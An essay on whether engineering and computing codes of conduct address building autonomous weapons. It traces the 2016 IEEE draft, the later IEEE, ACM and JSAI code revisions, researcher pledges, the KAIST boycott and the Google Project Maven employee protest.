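# Professional codes of conduct and work on autonomous weapons

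## What the IEEE draft of 2016 said was missing

A professional code sets out the ethics or conduct that a professional body expects of its members. Engineers and computer scientists have had such codes for decades, and most of the rules concern a member's own behaviour, such as reporting results truthfully, staying within their competence, refusing bribes and putting public safety first. During the 2010s, as armed forces moved toward weapons that pick their own targets, some engineers and AI researchers began to argue that a code should also cover what a member agrees to build. Others took other approaches, including public pledges, protests against an employer's military contracts, and rules that companies write for themselves.

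*Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a long draft on the ethics of autonomous systems, stated the argument about codes early and bluntly. It came from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest international professional body for engineers. The draft puts IEEE's membership at over 400,000 people in more than 160 countries, and the *Executive Summary* of the second version, published a year later, gives over 420,000. IEEE has less power than those numbers suggest. Engineers join by choice, a code binds only members and not the companies and ministries that employ them, and the heaviest penalty such a body can impose is normally expulsion. In most countries, an expelled software engineer could go on working in the same job.

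### Which weapons the argument is about

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. After a person switches it on, the weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a general "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore can't know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

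This definition covers more than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. The examples in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) include mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit) and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles. None of these needs AI. The definition excludes drones that only steer themselves and software that recommends targets to an officer. A weapon with automated functions is usually called semi-autonomous if a human still decides on each attack.

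Critics of autonomous weapons most often invoke the standard of meaningful human control, which requires a person who understands the situation to decide on individual attacks. The IEEE committee interpreted this strictly to mean that a commander is present and aware of events on the ground as they happen.

In 2016 the committee defined autonomy but not autonomous weapons. It used "autonomy" to mean handing decisions to a machine, and chess programs already have the relevant kind. The programmer hasn't foreseen every position, and the program's move may differ from the one a person would have made. Designers can hand over some functions and keep others, so a system might search for targets on its own without choosing which to attack. The committee also saw a difficulty with the phrase "in the loop". If a weapon requests permission to fire and the operator agrees in under a second, the permission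 is probably still good. If the answer takes several minutes, the scene may have changed. For version 2 the committee adopted the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon.

### A draft for comment

IEEE released version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 and invited public comments until the following March. More than a hundred people had contributed through committees, one of which covered autonomous weapons. According to the front matter, the document was not a code of conduct, position or policy statement, and its proposals were only "candidate recommendations", on which committee members might not fully agree. A co-chair of another committee told readers of Robohub, a robotics website, that the document was "not set in stone". The First Edition, published in 2019, also carries a notice that its views are the authors' and not necessarily IEEE policy.

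The claim about codes came from a committee of nine people, several of whom had taken sides on autonomous weapons. The chair, Richard Mallah, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter on the weapons in 2015. Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey helped lead a campaign to outlaw them. Ryan Gariepy had co-founded Clearpath, a robotics company that publicly opposed them. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Catherine Tessier of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA also sat on the committee. These affiliations don't make the argument wrong, but it was the committee's opinion, not that of the IEEE's 400,000 engineers.

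### Conduct and products

The committee wrote that professional codes "often have significant loopholes". Codes hold members to certain values but fail to hold the "artifacts and agents" that members create to the same values, as far as an object can be held to values. For example, an engineer who fakes an autonomous weapon's test results clearly violates a typical code, but one who tests the weapon honestly and delivers it on time may have done nothing that the code addresses, whatever the weapon then does. The committee thought this gap mattered for any invention with a significant probability of harmful outcomes for people and society, and it listed autonomous weapons first among such inventions.

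The draft's main remedy was to extend codes of conduct to cover a member's choice to create, or contribute to creating, technology "deemed threatening to humanity". It also called for the codes to give members "established recourse" for their concerns when a product conflicts with a code's values. The committee left open what recourse would mean in practice. A written rule would at least let an engineer refuse an assignment by citing the code, rather than only private conscience. It wouldn't restore the engineer's job if the employer then fired them, since a professional body has no say over that.

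The committee also wanted members to have somewhere to ask whether their work breaks human rights law or international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict, which limits who and what may be attacked, and how). This is the most modest proposal and probably the easiest to carry out, though an engineer on a classified programme could hardly describe the work to an outside adviser. The ICRC does something similar for technology companies, holding discussions to familiarise them with humanitarian law and with ways to design AI systems that support compliance, but an individual engineer with doubts lacks the legal support of a company with its own legal department.

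Later in the draft, the committee was much more specific about which weapons it considered unethical to build. These included autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control that their makers expect to be used offensively or to kill people, and any autonomous weapon for use against persons. Systems meant for use against humans had to be semi-autonomous, with a human operator controlling the critical functions, for instance through a hardware interlock. The committee ruled out "preventive self-defense" as an excuse. It left room for defensive autonomous weapons aimed at objects, such as incoming missiles, and suggested design features for autonomous weapons in general: markings that identify who deployed them, tamper-proof records of who authorised what, limited ammunition, and "circuit breakers" against runaway escalation. This design advice suggests that the committee did not expect members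 to avoid the field altogether.

Under the draft, members should also know their customer, consider foreseeable misuse, and think about the consequences of publishing their research. If they contribute to all or part of an autonomous weapon, they should take all reasonable measures to find out where the money comes from and what the technology is for. If the contribution will foreseeably and knowingly aid human decisions as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, this "may act as a justification" for the research.

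The committee wrote that weapons beyond human control undermine the core values in technologists' typical codes of conduct. If so, the codes already contain the relevant values, and a disciplinary panel could in principle apply them to weapons work without any new text. On this reading, the codes lack an explicit application to that work. This omission still matters, because a panel would struggle to punish a member under a general duty to avoid harm when the member's work was lawful and the code gave no warning.

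Version 2, in December 2017, raised the matter again in milder terms, as the third issue in its weapons chapter. The committee dropped the mention of loopholes from the heading and wrote instead that existing codes "may fail" to address the matter, but it kept most of the text beneath. It also named the bodies whose codes it meant, including IEEE itself and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the large body for computer scientists. This was an improvement, because the claim that codes often have significant loopholes is a factual one about particular documents, and in 2016 the committee had made it without naming a code or quoting a clause.

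### Who decides, and how far back

The weakest word in the main proposal is "deemed", because the committee didn't say who would decide. It could be a professional body's ethics panel, its board, a vote of the members, or each engineer alone, and these would reach different conclusions. IEEE has members in countries that arm against one another, and the same missile can look like a threat to humanity in one country and national defence in another. The test the committee attached, a significant probability of costly outcomes, doesn't narrow the proposal much either, since cars would meet it. The later passages are far more usable. Members can understand a rule against designing autonomous weapons that target people, and a panel can apply it, so a body acting on the draft would do better to copy that rule than the phrase about humanity.

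Even a clear rule needs someone to apply it. In a public comment on version 2, collected in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, software test engineer Ross Nippoldt listed industries from banking to tobacco where self-regulation had failed and asked for unbiased third-party checks. His comment was about the whole document, but it applies well to weapons because the members who know most about a weapons programme are often the ones whose salaries depend on it.

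Another difficulty is how remote a contribution can be from the weapon. The duty covers anyone who contributes, including the engineer who writes the targeting code, the one who designs the camera, and the academic whose image-recognition method everybody uses. The committee's answer was a foreseeability rule, similar to the one in ordinary negligence law, under which members are responsible for what they knew or could reasonably have found out. AI makes this rule harder to apply, because the same method may find tumours, pedestrians or tanks. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt call it virtually impossible to establish in advance which applications of AI can be turned into weapons. They also cite research suggesting that roboticists who favour a ban are often not properly aware of the military potential of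 their own inventions. If that is right, a foreseeability rule would cover people who knowingly work on weapons but miss most of the general research their work relies on. I think that is tolerable, though narrower than "contribute" implies.

Another public commenter, the professional engineer Emil Vlad, rejected the premise. Vlad argued that engineers should make autonomous systems as ethically neutral as they can and leave the responsibility to the user. Vlad's ideal was the knife, which can be used for good or bad depending on who holds it. The argument fits autonomous weapons badly, though as a general view of technology it has a long history and some appeal. According to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target, because sensors and a target profile determine it after activation. Engineers help develop both, so they make part of that choice when they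 design the weapon, whereas a knife leaves it all to the user.

The allowance for semi-autonomous weapons excuses work that supports human decisions, but the committee had already pointed out that such a decision can mean little when an operator merely approves what the machine proposes. The ICRC now lists AI decision-support systems, which process large amounts of data to assist military decisions, among the three military uses of AI that pose significant risks. The allowance could cover an engineer who builds one of these systems, although the committee qualified it with "may".

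### The case for building weapons

The committee assumed an oversight when it called the codes' silence a loophole, but it offered no evidence about the intentions behind the codes. The silence could equally be deliberate. Many engineers work for armed forces or their suppliers, most of that work is lawful, and a professional body might well decide that it should not tell them to stop.

Defenders of military engineering also have a positive case. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that a lawful and morally justified mission doesn't stop being so just because demonstrably reliable software replaces the pilot. He holds that a society owes the people it sends to fight as little risk as it can manage, and that its forces must use whichever available means comply best with the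 law of armed conflict. They may therefore use a machine once somebody has shown that it complies with the law at least as reliably as people do in similar circumstances. If the machine is also expected to reduce the risk to their own side and improve compliance, they are morally required to use it. For Lucas, engineers who build such systems in good faith and test them rigorously do work that is "legally permissible and morally justifiable". On this view, a code that required them to refuse could lead to more deaths, including civilian ones.

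Lucas would require everyone in the field to attend a legal seminar of at least eight hours and sign the precepts before continuing to work. Those who falsified safety tests, or stayed culpably ignorant, would face criminal prosecution, in some cases for war crimes, which is a far harsher penalty than expulsion from IEEE. Lucas also holds that nobody may delegate the decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight. This puts the precepts closer to the committee's position than Lucas's impatience with "moral hand-wringing" suggests.

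Much depends on the words "once somebody has shown". Lucas asks for benchmarks of human performance, set in advance, and names no weapon that has met them. The ICRC considers lawful use especially difficult when the targets are people, because their status and protection can change rapidly before a strike. For example, a weapon that recognises soldiers by outline alone could not tell whether one was surrendering.

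Galliott and colleagues add an argument about legitimacy. They say that the armed forces of a democracy act under a public mandate, test new weapons thoroughly and have their own reasons to drop unreliable ones, and that military AI can make attacks more selective and reduce casualties. A ban, they argue, would leave development to militias and secret programmes with fewer scruples. They are arguing against a ban by treaty, but this last point applies even more strongly to a professional code, which binds only engineers conscientious enough to join and obey. However, one could defend almost any work by saying that someone worse would otherwise do it. The appeal to democratic mandates also covers only those members who work for democracies.

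The committee replied that professional ethics "can and should have a higher standard" than the international talks on these weapons. Other professions already set standards above the law. The American Medical Association's code, for example, forbids doctors to take part in executions, which are legal in much of the United States. The ICRC likewise wants ethical concerns about autonomous weapons addressed in addition to legal compliance. It wants a new treaty to prohibit those that are unpredictable or that target people, and its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) still urges states to open negotiations. The call for a new treaty suggests that present law doesn't clearly forbid every weapon the committee called unethical.

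The committee would have let its members build missile defences and weapons where a person decides each attack, so the two sides are closer on these than they sound. They disagree about autonomous weapons that attack people. Galliott and colleagues would accept a system with no human in or on the loop at the moment of lethal action, provided people remain accountable for it within a wider system of control. The committee considered designing such a weapon unethical even if a government had ordered it and a court would allow it.

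## How the codes were revised from 2017 and what they say now

IEEE changed its own code in November 2017, eleven months after the 2016 draft appeared. It had approved the previous ten-point code in 1990 and altered it only lightly since. Under the first point, members accepted responsibility for making decisions "consistent with" the public's safety, health and welfare. The board of directors voted unanimously to strengthen this commitment. Members now undertake "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", wording that other American engineering societies had used for decades, and "to strive to comply with ethical design and sustainable development practices". The board also rewrote the point about public understanding, which now covers what new technologies, including "intelligent systems", can do and how they may affect society.

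IEEE made the change partly because interest in the ethics of AI was growing. One of the volunteers who led the revision sat on the executive committee of the initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design*. The revision had far more authority than the draft. IEEE's rules require it to publish a proposed change at least three months before the directors vote, ask for comments and let all its major boards discuss the change first.

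The word "paramount" matters in a dispute because it puts the public ahead of the employer's schedule or contract. "Ethical design" comes closest to what the weapons committee had wanted, since it concerns the product as well as the engineer's conduct. But members only have to strive for it, and the code doesn't define it. The point about intelligent systems is weaker still for this purpose, because an engineer could build an autonomous weapon and comply by explaining it clearly to the public.

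In June 2020 IEEE regrouped the points under three headings: integrity, fair treatment of others, and upholding the code. According to The Institute (2021), IEEE's magazine for members, nobody had re-examined the policies in many years, and the updates added commitments on harassment and privacy. Members must now also avoid unlawful conduct in their professional work and must not retaliate against people who report violations.

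The revision kept an older duty not to injure others "by false or malicious action". This duty is mostly about how people treat one another at work, though read alone it might seem to cover weapons, which the IEEE code never mentions. In IEEE's 2020 text, it stands beside the rules on harassment and discrimination, and the board expanded it to mention rumours and verbal or physical abuse. IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior* (2026), a set of slides for people who write the organisation's technical standards, still sums up the codes as integrity, fair treatment and no malicious injury.

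### Harm on purpose: the ACM code

ACM replaced its 1992 code in 2018 after putting three drafts to its members. An article in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, listed "autonomous machines making ethically significant decisions" among the concerns the drafters had heard from members, along with cyber security and bullying on social media. By the third draft, the drafters had left out some suggestions. They explained in the magazine that they thought existing parts of the code covered most of these, and that they were preparing examples and cases to go with the code.

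The most relevant rule for weapons is Principle 1.2, on avoiding harm. The 1992 version prohibited using computing in ways that harm users or the general public. Taken literally, that ruled out all weapons software, although many ACM members wrote such software. Under the 2018 version, those responsible for a system that does harm by design must make sure that the harm is ethically justified, and they must minimise harm whether or not they intended it.

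This closes much of the gap that the IEEE committee described, because the purpose of a weapon now needs a justification too. But the same wording also permits deliberate harm that can be justified, and it doesn't specify who has to be convinced.

One of the supplementary cases, the *Case Study* on automated weaponry, shows how ACM expects members to use the rule. In it, a fictional defence contractor, Q Industries, makes bomb-disposal robots and crowd-monitoring drones. After protesters attack its machines, Q adds facial recognition to identify people who may pose a threat, and then automatic tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons. Several governments secretly ask Q for lethal responses, from the targeted shooting of known individuals to small explosives, and Q agrees. Some of Q's original engineers resign and plan to speak out, and Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements.

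In its analysis, ACM concludes that Q violated Principle 1.2, because its weapons would inflict pain or death on innocent people without due process, and that it neglected the extraordinary care the code requires with machine learning. ACM considers the engineers right to warn the public, even in breach of their agreements. But it also considers the lawsuit justified and says the engineers "must accept the consequences", so the code supports engineers who act on conscience but does not protect them from being sued.

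The case is less helpful on autonomous weapons in war than its title suggests. Most of the analysis deals with surveillance and the supposedly non-lethal weapons, and the victims are demonstrators and bystanders. ACM doesn't treat the lack of a human decision as wrong in itself. A contractor whose drones attack enemy soldiers could accept the whole analysis and continue its work, as long as it had an argument that the harm was justified. No principle in the code itself mentions autonomous weapons.

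### The Japanese rule for machines

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) did almost exactly what the 2016 committee had wanted for members' "artifacts and agents", apparently on its own. It discussed a draft code in June 2016 and finished an updated version that December, the month in which the IEEE draft came out, and its board approved the text in 2017. Under Article 9 of *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017), AI itself "must abide by the policies described above in the same manner" as members.

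Article 2 of the JSAI policies says members "must not use AI with the intention of harming others", directly or indirectly. It has no exception for justified harm, so it is stricter than the ACM code on this point. If AI systems must obey the same article, a machine that selects and kills people plainly violates it, and a weapon with an operator in charge arguably does too. Article 7 adds that members should try to prevent others from misusing their research, and that nobody who discovers and reports misuse should suffer a loss. The IEEE committee had asked for this kind of recourse, but JSAI doesn't say how it would stop an employer from dismissing someone who reports misuse.

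However, Article 9 requires AI to follow the guidelines only "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". An army doesn't need its drones to become members of society, and under the article the only consequence for a drone that doesn't follow the guidelines is that it doesn't become one. In a covering statement, Matsuo (2017), who chaired the society's ethics committee, compared the article to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and presented it as a way to start a discussion about what it would mean for AI to comply. The society had no immediate plan to check whether papers or research projects conformed. JSAI's article is the closest match to the committee's demand, but it is a topic for debate and not a rule that anyone applies.

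### The weapons chapter after version 2

The weapons committee, by then led by Peter Asaro, did not get its own proposal into the final book. In the acknowledgements of the 2019 First Edition, IEEE explains that "for timing reasons" it left out the chapters on autonomous weapons, on virtual and augmented reality, and on the safety of very advanced AI. IEEE said the chapters could still appear, in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere, once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

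Timing may well fully explain the omission, since two chapters unrelated to weapons also missed the deadline. IEEE had also asked the public about version 2, and respondents included Reyes Jiménez-Segovia, a doctoral researcher in Seville who specialised in autonomous weapons and humanitarian law. Still, the omission left readers of the finished guide without the rules on which weapons not to build. The guide now says only in general terms that creators should guard against misuse, and that governments and industry should identify decisions they will never delegate to machines. *IEEE Releases Ethics Guide in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Design* (2019), which presented the guide to members of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, listed all eight general principles and had no reason to mention weapons.

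IEEE's standards arm returned to the subject in 2021, when an expert committee it had convened published a paper on the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons, including human control, testing and military procurement. In 2024 a research group within the standards arm set out a framework for human decision-making across the whole life of a military AI system, starting well before anyone uses it. Both documents help engineers who have already decided to work in defence, but they give less help with the decision itself, which was the question the 2016 committee had raised about the codes.

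### One assignment, several codes

Suppose a drone manufacturer asks an engineer who belongs to both IEEE and ACM to write target-recognition software for a drone meant to attack vehicles and people. The drone normally waits for an operator to confirm each attack, but the customer can turn confirmation off in the settings. The customer is the engineer's government, and the contract is legal.

The IEEE code in force before November 2017 required the engineer to be competent for the task and honest about the results. If tests showed that the software sometimes mistook a farm truck for a military one, the engineer had to disclose this promptly as a danger to the public. The code didn't specify to whom, and on a classified project the disclosure would probably have stayed inside the company. It also didn't specify whether civilians in a foreign war counted as "the public". Once the customer knew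 the error rate and accepted it, the engineer could finish the job without violating the code.

The 2016 committee would have told the engineer to refuse the assignment in this form, because the drone can attack people without a human decision. The confirmation setting doesn't change this, since the customer can switch it off. But the engineer could offer to fit the kind of hardware interlock the committee suggested, which blocks every attack until a person approves it and can't be removed through a menu. The work would then be acceptable.

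Today's IEEE code gives the engineer better language to argue with, but the outcome would probably be the same. The engineer can argue that public safety is paramount and that a removable safeguard is not ethical design. The manager can reply that the code doesn't define ethical design, and that the IEEE book with nearly that title has no chapter on weapons. The engineer has the stronger case if civilians would be in obvious danger, but the code doesn't specifically address whether it is right in principle to let a machine decide to kill a soldier.

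ACM's code is harder to apply because the drone harms people by design, so the engineer has to ask whether that harm is justified and whether the design minimizes it. An interlock might well reduce the harm. But two conscientious members could still disagree about the drone as specified. One might follow George Lucas and ask for test results comparing the drone's compliance with the law of war to that of people. The other might hold that no test result justifies leaving the choice to a machine. Each could claim to have complied with the code. If the engineer were a member of JSAI, its Article 2 would strongly favor refusal, but a determined manager might point out that it forbids members to "use" AI for harm and that the air force would be the one using the drone.

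### Complaints and penalties

If an IEEE member takes the job anyway, anyone with personal knowledge of a violation can file a complaint. According to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, a guide to the process, a review committee hears from those involved, decides whether the behaviour broke the code, and prepares findings. The consequences range from education to suspension or loss of membership. IEEE's bylaws (2022) also provide for censure and loss of membership grade.

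A complaint about the drone would probably not get that far. IEEE says in its guidance on the complaints line that it accepts reports only about its own business and activities, and none about other organisations, "including the employers of members". The categories it lists include conference finances, plagiarism, electioneering and misuse of IEEE funds. Serious violations of the code of ethics are also listed, but a weapon that a member designs for an outside company is hard to describe as IEEE business. IEEE tells members who want help with their employers to talk to those employers or find their own lawyer. The 2016 committee had asked for "established recourse" in this situation. IEEE also keeps the outcome of each case confidential, even from the person who complained, so outsiders have little chance of learning whether it has ever disciplined anyone over a weapon.

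Professional bodies can do a little more for members who get into trouble by obeying the code. The book *Engineering Ethics* describes an engineer named Castro who was suing an employer for wrongful dismissal. IEEE's society for the social implications of technology investigated and promised to file a brief in Castro's support. IEEE may do this for a member who has upheld its code, but it doesn't have to. The book treats the episode as evidence of how powerless such societies are over employers.

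Expulsion from a professional body is a serious penalty when it takes away someone's livelihood. Doctors need a licence, and a licensing board that revokes it ends their practice. Most software engineers need no licence, and few have wanted one. In 2019 NCEES, the council that runs the American engineering exams, dropped its software exam for lack of candidates. The University of Oxford points out, on a page about codes for AI, that work in the field is so diverse that there may be no professional body to match it, and that people can simply ignore a general statement of principles. Many AI researchers belong to neither IEEE nor ACM.

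A weakly enforced code could still work by persuasion. ACM describes its own as "a contract among ourselves as professionals" and calls computing professionals the first line of defence against misuse. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University tested the code's influence in 2018, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each posed an ethical choice. Telling one group to consider the ACM code had no observable effect on its answers compared with those of a control group.

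This result is discouraging but unsurprising for a document that most people skim once. It is also narrow, because the researchers measured answers to hypothetical questions straight after a brief prompt, with no job, colleague or customer at stake, and a sample of 168 could miss a small effect. They also didn't test whether a code helps an engineer who already objects to an assignment to refuse it, which is the use that matters most here. Refusing may be easier with a rule to cite, and a manager may find a rule harder to argue with than a feeling. But the rule has to be definite about the assignment, and the IEEE and ACM codes contain no definite rule on autonomous weapons.

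### Waiting for the law

The firmest requirement in the IEEE code is to avoid unlawful conduct, and JSAI's members likewise promise to respect the law. ACM, by contrast, lets its members break a rule for a compelling ethical reason if they accept responsibility for doing so. A duty to obey the law rules out only what the law prohibits, and no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons.

States had a chance to begin changing this in November 2026, when the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, under which they have discussed the subject for years, held a review conference in Geneva. Most participating countries wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant, and the conference could decide only by consensus. The parties reached a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. As the conference's president,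 Julien Thoni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Thoni expects that process to work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states may keep under regulation. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, and campaigners called the result watered down.

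A treaty would strengthen the codes without changing their wording. The IEEE code's clause on unlawful conduct currently gives the member in the example no reason to refuse to write the software. If states banned autonomous weapons that target people and put the ban into national law, writing the software would break that clause.

Chemists are in the position that the 2016 committee wanted for engineers, but in their case the treaty came before the ethical guidelines. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. It forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons and obliges them to make the same acts a crime for their citizens. In 2015, a group of chemists from more than twenty countries worked with the organisation that oversees the convention to write the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which call on chemists to prevent the misuse of their work and to make sure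 that the people they supervise do so too. The guidelines carry no penalties of their own and hardly need any, because a chemist who makes nerve gas for a weapon can already go to prison under national law.

The convention also addresses the problem of dual use, which troubled the IEEE committee. It defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling shells. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could exempt an academic who publishes an image-recognition method but cover an engineer who adapts it to find people for a drone to attack. Inspectors would find compliance harder to check, because making nerve gas leaves physical traces, while a drone that waits for confirmation may differ from one that doesn't by only a line of software.

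## Researchers' pledges and the Project Maven protest, 2014 to 2018

While professional bodies revised their codes, some researchers and robot makers issued public statements on autonomous weapons. In many of these, the signers asked governments for a ban, and in a few they made promises about their own work. Only such a promise fills the gap that the IEEE committee saw in the codes, because someone who calls for a ban is still free to build the weapons until it takes effect.

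### From Clearpath to the letters of 2015 and 2017

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of autonomous vehicles with 56 employees, pledged on 13 August 2014 "to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". In an open letter, its co-founder Ryan Gariepy, who later sat on the IEEE committee, also called for an international ban on machines that can take potentially lethal action without a human making the final decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) that it believed this was the first such pledge by a company.

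Clearpath kept its military customers, including the Canadian and American defence departments, and planned to go on selling them autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. The IEEE committee later set a similar limit. An employer's promise has an advantage over a code of conduct, since engineers don't have to refuse an assignment that their company has already turned down. But Clearpath's promise didn't bind other companies, and its owners could drop it at any time.

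The best-known statement of the period, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" but does not commit its signers to refuse weapons work. It explicitly excludes remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. Researchers released the letter on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference. The signers argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and eventually reach terrorists and dictators. An early count by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 others, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The total later reached 34,378. The signers wrote that most AI researchers have "no interest in building AI weapons", but they cited no survey.

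In August 2017 the founders of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies urged the United Nations to act on autonomous weapons. Clearpath Robotics (2017), whose founders signed, called this the first joint stance by companies in the field. Formal UN talks began that November, but states did not agree on a ban. In March 2018 Righetti, Pham and colleagues (2018) complained in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a column in IEEE's robotics magazine, that roboticists had largely stayed silent although they supplied much of the technology. They asked the profession to establish ethical norms for weapons with increased autonomy. One of the four, Raja Chatila, chaired the initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design*, so even the leader of that work thought the norms were still missing.

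### The boycott of KAIST

KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened a centre for defence and AI in February 2018 with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The Korea Times reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, asked KAIST's president for assurances, received none, and organised a boycott.

In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), Walsh and the other signers promised not to visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to its projects until the president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The 56 signers came from 30 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

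The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity". The signers ended the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). They had made a specific demand of a named institution that needed their cooperation, and they got what they wanted far faster than the thousands who had petitioned governments.

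It is harder to say whether the boycott changed any research. Shin denied that KAIST had ever planned autonomous weapons, and the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect the laboratory. According to the Taipei Times (2018), the centre would still work on command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and object tracking and recognition. Autonomous weapons also need object recognition. Walsh did not object to military AI in general, and in *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) he told Times Higher Education that clearing a minefield was a perfect job for a robot.

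### The pledge of July 2018

The Future of Life Institute went further with its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, released at the same conference in 2018. Signers still called on governments to pass laws, but in the meantime they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. More than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed when the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced it on 18 July, and the count later reached 5,218. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, signed as an individual.

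This is very close to the rule the IEEE committee had wanted in the codes. The words "participate in" cover people who do only part of the work. The pledge defines the weapons much as the Red Cross does, but it doesn't define "support", so a signer who publishes a general method for recognising people in images would have to decide alone whether the promise covers it. The pledge has no process for complaints, investigations or penalties, so a signer who breaks it risks only embarrassment if someone notices.

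Several learned societies signed the pledge, including the European Association for Artificial Intelligence and the Brazilian Computer Society, but IEEE and ACM are not on the list of organisations that signed. A signature doesn't oblige a society's members to do anything unless the society also changes its code of conduct, so these societies had made promises only about their own activities.

In October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Clearpath and the Chinese company Unitree, made a new pledge not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or help anyone else do so (Michigan Tech, 2022). The pledge covers remotely controlled guns as well as autonomous ones, but not robots designed as weapons from the start. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the pledge "does not rule out future cooperation" with armed forces (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

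### What Google built for Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Government staff and a contractor labelled objects in the footage, and companies used the labelled examples to train neural networks to find similar objects in new video. An analyst then looked at what the software had marked. The initial goal was 38 classes of objects, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

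*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped them, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

Google won its part of Project Maven in September 2017 through a contractor, ECS Federal, which kept Google's name out of view. Many employees heard about the contract only in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Executives described the contract as worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that they expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

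### The employees' letter and Google's answer

The employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full text of their letter. They demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Such a policy would go far beyond autonomous weapons and cover, for example, the navigation system of a troop transport.

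More than 3,100 people had signed by early April and nearly 4,000 by mid-May, when Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Some objected to using algorithms in potentially lethal work, or to any military work at all. Others were just as troubled that management now listened so little. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

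Google replied that the software flagged images for human review and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees answered that a customer could easily use it for those tasks after delivery. Google also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have used anyway. Academics supporting the employees pointed out that Google was providing engineers as well as code. By April, according to Fortune (2018), Greene reportedly regretted that Google had signed the contract before it had principles for such work.

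On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. This met part of the employees' first demand, although work continued for another nine months. On their second demand, Google did not commit that day to refusing other military AI contracts, but it published rules on AI within the week.

None of the main protest documents appeals to a professional code. The employees relied on Google's stated values, its motto "Don't be evil", and the risk to its reputation and recruitment. Academics invoked international law, public accountability and the case for a treaty in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who campaign against autonomous weapons. By 25 June, 1,179 people had signed it. *Tech should not be in the business of war*, a Tech Workers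 Coalition petition with 332 signatures, states that tech workers "must adopt binding ethical standards", implying that none existed. *Students Pledge to Refrain from Interviewing with Google*, hosted on MoveOn's site, opens with the medical maxim "First, do no harm" and commits students not to interview with Google until it leaves Maven and gives up military technology.

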